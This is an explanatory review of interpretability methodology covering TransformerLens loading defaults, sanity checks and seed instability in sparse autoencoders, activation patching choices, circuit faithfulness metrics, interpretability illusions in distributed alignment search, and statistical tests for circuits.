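Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, reversed the default. The new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the original weights, and the old preprocessing now requires a separate command. The library's migration guide calls this the biggest change in behavior. Larson planned to support HookedTransformer until the end of version 3. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, the developers removed it in version 4.0 in September 2026, so only projects on older versions can still use it.

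TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the old preprocessing for direct logit attribution and warns that the original weights give wrong answers there. The warning makes sense if the analysis code multiplies the normalized stream by $W_U$ and leaves out $\gamma$, which is harmless only when $W_U$ already contains it. Suppose a component contributes $(2,-1,-1)$ to the normalized stream, $\gamma$ is $(1,3,1)$, and the column of $W_U$ for some token is $(1,1,0)$. The component's true contribution to that token is $2-3=-1$, so the code's answer of $2-1=+1$ is a mistake, unlike the sign change from centering.

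They also recommend preprocessing for anyone who studies the size of the residual stream. If $m$ is the stream's mean, then in GPT-2

$$\lVert x\rVert^2=\lVert x-m\mathbf{1}\rVert^2+768\,m^2$$

The last term measures something no layer reads, and centering removes it. They advise against preprocessing when generating text or matching HuggingFace's logits. They say folding would stop the logits from matching, but folding alone changes the logits only through rounding, whereas centering the unembedding shifts them.

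The defaults can therefore change a fairly narrow set of results, mainly scores computed from weights, credit for single tokens, and ablations that set a head to zero. Most patching experiments and studies of attention patterns or neuron activations should come out the same under either convention. The old defaults were also not consistently worse, since folding arguably gives the better composition score and prevents the mistake with $\gamma$.

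The switch may now cause more confusion than the old default did. For about four years, people who loaded GPT-2 in TransformerLens without changing the settings got the same preprocessed weights, so their scores were at least comparable with each other. A student who calculates composition scores with the new loader's defaults today and compares them with a 2024 paper could find that most of the strongest connections have changed. Unless the paper gives its version and settings, the student may spend weeks looking for a bug or, worse, report the difference as a discovery about GPT-2.

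## Do sparse autoencoders find a model's features or make their own?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can affect far more results than a loading default, because it will return a dictionary even for a network that has learned nothing. Two teams have used randomization to test how good a dictionary can look. One trained ordinary SAEs on a transformer whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. The other used ordinary transformers but kept parts of the SAEs random.

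### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

| Version | What the team did to the model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
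| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output |
| Step 0 | Used the weights Pythia had before training began |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but fed in random vectors in place of the tokens |

In the control, the word "tasks" enters the model as a new random vector each time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently. The team expected descriptions of these latents to do no better than guessing.

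Each SAE kept only its 32 most active latents per token, and its dictionary had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. The team sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each one. To score the descriptions by "fuzzing", they gave the same model texts with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description alone whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

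On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomized versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored relatively low, but their gap with the trained version was narrower in larger models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

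One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, the team took the texts that activated it most and worked out what share $\pi_t$ of its total activation fell on each distinct token $t$. They then computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t \pi_t\ln\pi_t$$

which is 0 for a latent that responds only to "tasks" and about 3 for one that responds equally to 20 different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models it stayed low. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control had the highest entropy of all and its latents meant nothing. But only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

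The printed examples show the difference clearly. Nine latents come from the randomized versions of the largest model, and each responds to a single word or fragment in its top three texts, such as "papers", "tasks", "small" or "Stark". The Llama model's descriptions didn't always reflect this. It described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Some of the trained model's latents are simple too, with one responding mostly to "Security" and another to "Development".

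### What a random network can preserve

Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later chose a more cautious title that matches their conclusion. They argue that a high average score can't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

The scoring may partly explain the results. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic description pipeline. A latent that responds to one word is among the easiest to describe, and describing a harder one doesn't earn a higher score.

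A deeper reply is that a random network may preserve sparse structure that was in the text all along. Most words are absent from most sentences, and so are most topics. Let $z$ be a long list of such features, nearly all zero, and let the input vector be $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. If a random layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$, then

$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

The same few features are active as before, but their directions are new. An SAE that finds them is correct, but the features reflect the structure of English rather than anything the network does with it.

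Real layers aren't purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed data through small random networks with a ReLU. They found signs that such networks add sparsity. When they fed in Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output for structured data. They left open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in the random Pythia models. The latents describe the text if random layers mostly preserve structure, or the architecture if they mostly create it, and neither would show a researcher what the model learned.

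Earlier tests had distinguished trained networks from random ones quite well. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on it. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and the team couldn't make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the text alone would. Heap and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, since the gap they found between trained and random models was also widest in small models. Bricken and colleagues had also read through the latents, and a human reader notices when many of them respond to single tokens.

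*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on models trained on records of chess and Othello games. It measured how well individual latents tracked facts about the board ("coverage") and how well the latents together recovered the whole position ("reconstruction"), with 1 as a perfect score. SAEs on models with random weights scored 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello on coverage, and 0.01 and 0.08 on reconstruction. SAEs on the trained models scored much higher.

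Heap and colleagues answer that board games differ from language. A word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse structure in text lines up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept needn't be rare. That may be right, but the choice of test probably matters too. Whether a knight still stands on f3 depends on every move since it got there, so a network has to keep track of it. A latent can get a good fuzzing score without the network tracking anything comparable. A language test based on facts that no single word reveals might separate trained from random models just as clearly.

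Researchers have since found other differences between trained models and random copies. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly the latents' directions cover the space in dictionaries that EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained by the same recipe on a small model and on a random copy of it. The unevenness stayed near its minimum for the random copy and was higher for the trained model at all ten layers. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that fitting an SAE doesn't always produce the same geometry. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE, and reports finding nothing coherent in random copies of three larger models.

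### A test with a known answer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, so that they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point as

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had every advantage, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. The team then looked for the latent closest in direction to each true feature. They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in $x$ that the SAE reproduces.

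They tested four popular designs. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some inputs keep more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched 3 of the 3,200 features.

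The team then made some features far more common than others, as in real text, with frequencies from about 6% down to three in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reproduce much of the data while missing most of the features.

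TopK's success is the best counterevidence to the synthetic test, because it shows that an SAE can recover thousands of overlapping features in at least one setting. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data whose features form hierarchies and occur together. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other SAEs.

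Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage comes from the simplicity of the artificial data, since on a real language model, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as trained ones. This doesn't quite follow, because scores that don't distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one also can't show whether the trained one found the model's features.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

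An SAE's encoder decides when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds. Korznikov and colleagues made three baselines by restricting one or the other:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
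- The soft-frozen decoder can turn its directions a little, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension, and compared them in four ways. The best baseline explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. On automated interpretability, where guessing scores 0.5, the baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. In sparse probing, where a single latent is used to predict a concept such as a person's profession, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72.

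The fourth comparison was causal editing. The researchers replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72.

These pairs look worse for SAEs than the full results do, because different baselines supply the best scores. For a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma, the results were:

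| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

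The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying close enough to a given feature for a latent to reach it is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can get part of the way. If its starting direction is $w_0$ and the feature's direction $f$ is at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$w=0.8\,w_0+0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So this baseline could learn a good deal about the model, and its strong scores are weaker evidence that random directions are enough. The frozen decoder is a stricter test, although its encoder still learns which texts should activate each latent.

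A fully random encoder did worse than a learned one in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which tested them on matching terms with the same meaning, including terms from different biomedical vocabularies. On the biomedical tasks, the learned latents scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than those of a random encoder of the same width, on a ranking score from 0 to 1. The random encoder also did worse than the model's plain activations. The comparison was slightly uneven, because 11% of the random latents were never active in the sample used to set their threshold, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

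Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. Trained SAEs usually contain something that random ones lack, but a score of 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing what a partly random SAE would score.

### Absorption and splitting

Even an SAE that finds real structure can divide it in ways that come from its own training. One example is feature absorption, which happens when one feature implies another.

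Take a model with a direction $f_1$ for "starts with L" and a direction $f_2$ for "lion", both of length one and at right angles. On "lemon" the activation is $f_1$, and on "lion" it is $f_1+f_2$. An SAE with one latent for each direction has to activate both on "lion", at a sparsity cost of $1+1=2$. It could instead turn the "lion" latent to point along $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and keep the "starts with L" latent off:

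$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt{2}}=f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty has dropped to $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves a general version of this, in which reconstruction is perfect at any degree of absorption and the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

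The researcher then has a latent that looks like a detector for words beginning with L but doesn't activate on "lion". Its strongest examples would all begin with L. Someone who used it to find every such word might conclude that the model doesn't know how "lion" is spelled.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw it with base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. They found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. So the number of base64 features a researcher finds in the model depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

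Splitting can still reveal something about the model. Of the three latents, one fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the team decoded its examples and found that they contained ordinary text. The team hadn't expected the model to distinguish base64 strings that encode text from other base64 strings. They also traced the separate latent for digits to the tokenizer, which would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so after a single digit the model can predict that the next token won't be another digit.

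Bricken and colleagues suggested that small dictionaries summarize a finer set of true features, which a large enough dictionary would reveal. Absorption makes this less certain, because a larger dictionary has more narrow latents that can activate in place of a general one.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a value called the seed. If SAEs uncovered a model's own features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7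 with its partner's.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160m with different random seeds, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched latents looked good. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. A researcher who used another seed would probably not have seen it.

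Two SAEs can describe the same activations equally well without sharing any features. Suppose the activations are spread evenly in all directions across a plane. One SAE has three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, which can describe any point with at most two active. Another has latents at 60°, 180° and 300°, which do equally well. The closest latents from the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is too low to count as a match by the usual cutoff.

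This seems to be part of what happens in real models. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in almost none. The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. In the team's artificial data, 20 features confined to one plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while features outside the plane nearly always reappeared.

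Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. So seed dependence is a stronger reason to doubt that an SAE lists a model's features than to doubt any particular latent that recurs across seeds.

How stable latents are across seeds depends on how the SAE is trained. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were much more stable, with up to 81% stable latents, but explained less of the variance. More training helped, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that fewer than 4% of latents had a unique match across seeds in several newer models. Yet pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, had consistent effects across seeds. This suggests that findings about a whole dictionary can be reproducible even when its individual latents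 are not.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable, though their descriptions could still score highly. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which Heap and colleagues' scores did not.

The team also built a new SAE by pooling the latents from many seeds, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often and training the result briefly. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. This method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

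### How shared code and benchmarks could spread these artifacts

Everyone who downloads the same SAE gets a dictionary trained from the same random seed. A hundred papers could report the same latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary without any of them testing whether it appears in a second dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Another group had reported good matches between latents in neighboring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think those matches probably depend on the shared seed.

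Latents in different layers could look related mainly because their SAEs started from the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that a tenth of the way through training one of their SAEs, most latents still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. If two latents start in the same direction and then move in unrelated directions until each has a cosine of 0.8 with it, their cosine with each other is still about $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. It is uncertain how much of this similarity survives a full training run. A researcher who had trained the SAEs would have known the seeds, but one who downloaded them had no reason to ask whether the seeds were the same.

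Shared training code can spread absorption, because every library that trains SAEs for sparsity builds in the same incentive. Several laboratories could therefore find that a "starts with L" latent misses the same words. Critics of SAEs also depend on shared code. Heap and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose both trained with EleutherAI's software, and Korznikov and colleagues used dictionary_learning. Their results would be somewhat stronger if each had been repeated with the other library.

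A benchmark can also favor artifacts, since designers keep whichever SAE scores best. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of the measures in SAEBench, the field's standard suite, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. One, Spurious Correlation Removal, trains a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male, and checks whether removing a few latents corrects the confusion. The other, Targeted Probe Perturbation, checks whether removing latents for one concept leaves classifiers for related concepts intact. At some settings, both measures gave an SAE lower scores as it trained.

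Chanin also used artificial data to build a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the true features. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal at the usual setting. When the test removed 500 latents, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64), so a designer who raised an SAE's score could have been making the SAE worse.

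Sparse probing did better, with scores that rose with the recovery of true features (correlations of up to 0.87). The most reliable measure was a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. This qualifies Korznikov and colleagues' results, because a measure can be too weak to separate a trained SAE from a partly random one on a real model and still tend to give higher scores to SAEs that recover more true features.

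Chanin had helped build the suite and found the fault using public code that anyone could rerun, but only more than a year after the release. In the meantime, small improvements were especially hard to judge. When Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, on nine of the measures a different version scored best for each seed.

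## Do causal experiments catch the artifacts?

People who defend a feature or a probe against such doubts usually appeal to interventions. A latent can have a good description even if the network doesn't use it, but if changing the latent changes the answer in the predicted way, the network seems to depend on it. This argument is strong when the intervention is simple, but weaker when a researcher has searched for the intervention with the largest effect. Korznikov and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their partly random SAE worked as well as a fully trained one for editing facts about Paris.

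### The indirect-object task

The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When Mary and John arrived, John handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually score its performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about $e^{3.5}\approx33$ times as likely as the wrong one.

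Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). On their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 then send a signal that reduces attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads in later layers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely.

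### Choices in a patching experiment

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried to find these heads again with different patching methods. They ran GPT-2 on a corrupted prompt and restored one head's output at a time from the original prompt. To corrupt the prompt, they either replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or added random noise to that token's vector. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

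Each recipe found 6 of the circuit's 13 main heads when the measure was the probability of "Mary", but the two sets of 6 differed. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence suggests that the head helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never arose in training. On normal prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After the swap, they showed the same pattern with the names reversed, but after the noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

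The choice of output measure also affected which heads were detected. After the swap, the probability of "Mary" averaged only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. A harmful head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. One of the negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and was missed, but it was detected when the measure was the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

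The original choice, corrupting the second "John", had missed most of the three name movers. Corrupting the two earlier names instead revealed all three with almost every recipe. So in this task, a poor recipe mostly missed real parts of the circuit and seldom identified false ones.

### How faithful is the circuit?

Once researchers have a circuit, they test it by ablating everything else, which means overwriting those activations to remove their information. The faithfulness score is the share of the model's logit difference that survives:

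$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{model}}}\times100\%$$

Wang and colleagues got 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at seven earlier works and found that no two had used the same ablation method. The value that replaces an activation is one of the main differences:

| Replacement | What happens to the information |
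|---|---|
| Zero | All of it goes, including what every prompt shares |
| Mean over similar prompts | What varies between prompts goes, and what they share stays |
| Value from another prompt | As with the mean, but the other prompt's details come in |

The choice of replacement values can change the result. In a task where Pythia names which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing all activations with their means brought accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport brought accuracy down to 0%, because the model now named the other sport.

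Researchers also choose between nodes and edges. Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes the input to only one later component. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the test closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Other combinations of settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

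Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives $2.5/2.5=100\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75\%+200\%)/2=137.5\%$. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores.

More than one of these scores may be valid. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Zeroing that edge breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, since positions are the same in every prompt. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because they used values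 from other prompts, while the reference circuit they were scored against assumed zeros. When the reference circuit was also based on values from other prompts, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

So the choice of ablation partly defines the question. In the names task, researchers who zero components are asking which ones make GPT-2 output the right name, including those that make it output a name at all. With mean ablation, they take it for granted that a name comes next and ask only which components determine the right one. Both questions are reasonable, but a score of 87% means little to a reader who doesn't know which one the researchers asked.

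### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Patching a whole head or layer is fairly crude, so researchers also patch single directions within an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find such a direction, usually the one whose patch best produces the intended answer. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can go wrong.

Take a component whose activation has two entries, $(a,b)$. The entry $a$ is 1 if Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 if John does, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $b$, and would switch to the other name if it rose to 1, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. Copying the whole activation from a Mary-first prompt into a John-first prompt changes $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, which has no effect on the output. Now patch only along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

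$$(-1,0)+\big[v\cdot(1,0)-v\cdot(-1,0)\big]\,v=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\,v=(0,1)$$

The entry $b$ is now 1, and the answer switches. The diagonal tracks the order of the names because of $a$ and affects the output because of $b$. A researcher would conclude that the model uses this direction to pass on the order of the names, although the component does not do this in normal use.

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons that write to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction in the MLP of layer 8, which has no significant role in the known circuit. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the effect of patching fell to 13.5%,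 whereas a faithful direction should have kept its effect.

The team thought it implausible that the layer really holds two features that normally cancel out, because the same would have to be true of practically every MLP layer between two communicating components. They didn't reject direction patching altogether, and a direction they found in the residual stream passed their further checks.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They blamed the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. The first objection has some support in the original paper, where Makelov and colleagues illustrate the illusion with a three-neuron network and acknowledge in a footnote that rotating the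 neurons would turn the "illusory" direction into the faithful one. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues also argued that directions found by DAS remain useful for predicting and controlling a model. That is a good defense of using DAS to steer GPT-2, but it doesn't help a researcher find where GPT-2 stores the order of the names.

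Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested the disagreement on a much larger scale by comparing DAS directions with patches of the whole activation at the same place. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. In the example above, the diagonal raises $b$ by 1, the other diagonal lowers it by 1, and the whole patch does nothing. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions push the output the opposite way.

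Across six small models, patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one model reading a movie review, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as changing the entire input would. Patching only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far, mostly by making the last word attend more to the verb. At 4,300 places, the DAS direction had a significant positive effect and the whole activation did not, though the effects there were usually small.

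When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximizing the right answer, most of the excess disappeared. This supports Wu and colleagues in blaming training, but the objective responsible is standard, so the problem extends well beyond Makelov's experiments. The excess can also appear without training. Outside the names task, the average change in the activation and the direction to which the output is most sensitive each had about 0.9 times the effect of the whole activation. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect of the whole activation, much like the diagonal.

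A shared benchmark had given higher scores for these inflated effects. CausalGym scores methods by how far their patches move the output, and DAS scored well above the other methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the two prompts, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. With the bug fixed, several simpler methods rose to about the level of whole-activation patching. DAS still scored above that level, so its lead is a poor reason to prefer it.

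### One network, many explanations

Even if a researcher avoids all these mistakes and finds a circuit that passes every test, another circuit may pass them too. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed tests. Méloux and colleagues checked whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to search completely.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 of them reproduced the network's answers perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could also be read as different logic gates. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

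Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not yield a single explanation. The team tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons, all of which passed the intervention tests perfectly. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. The second result may be reassuring for people who study language models, but no network in the main experiments had just one circuit with one interpretation.

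Not all of these explanations contradict each other. If two neurons both compute "A or B", an account that uses one of them can be as true as an account that uses the other. This is a case of overdetermination, in which the network contains more than one sufficient cause of an output. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output "Mary". Ablating either head alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. Backup components in some language models can lead to the same mistake, because they are normally inactive and take over when another component is ablated.

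The researcher needs a different experiment, such as ablating both heads together, because running the same ablation on a million prompts only measures the zero more precisely. Trying every combination soon takes a lot of compute, since GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when an experiment can settle a claim about a mechanism. Let $D^*$ be the average information per trial that separates the actual network from the closest one for which the claim is false. Establishing the claim with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ then takes an average of at least

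$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If $D^*$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 5%, that is about 300. If the rival networks give identical results in the chosen experiment, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials is enough. The team built two such networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs matched exactly at the chosen delay. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

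### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal tests become even weaker when researchers allow complicated translations between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. DAS uses a rotation as the translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible function is allowed, a perfect translation exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer and that every layer can still produce every output.

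The rough reason is that if every input has its own activation, a flexible enough function can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the function performed.

In practice, the function doesn't need to be very complex. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks to search Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for an algorithm that solves the names task. Models of every size passed 100% of the intervention tests even with random weights. Researchers often recommend causal tests as a remedy for misleading probes, such as the one that predicted sentiment from a random BERT, but here untrained networks passed a causal test.

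Two further results make the problem less serious. The translation failed on names that hadn't appeared in training, so it had learned something specific to the training names. Linear translations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Restricting the search to linear translations therefore helps a good deal. But a researcher who does so has assumed that the network stores the information linearly, and can't cite the result as evidence that it does. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations.

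### Statistical tests for circuits

Many circuit papers report a faithfulness score without saying what score would count as failure. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, then $|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12|$ should be below a small tolerance.
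- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. The circuit for the names task and one for comparing years failed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test.

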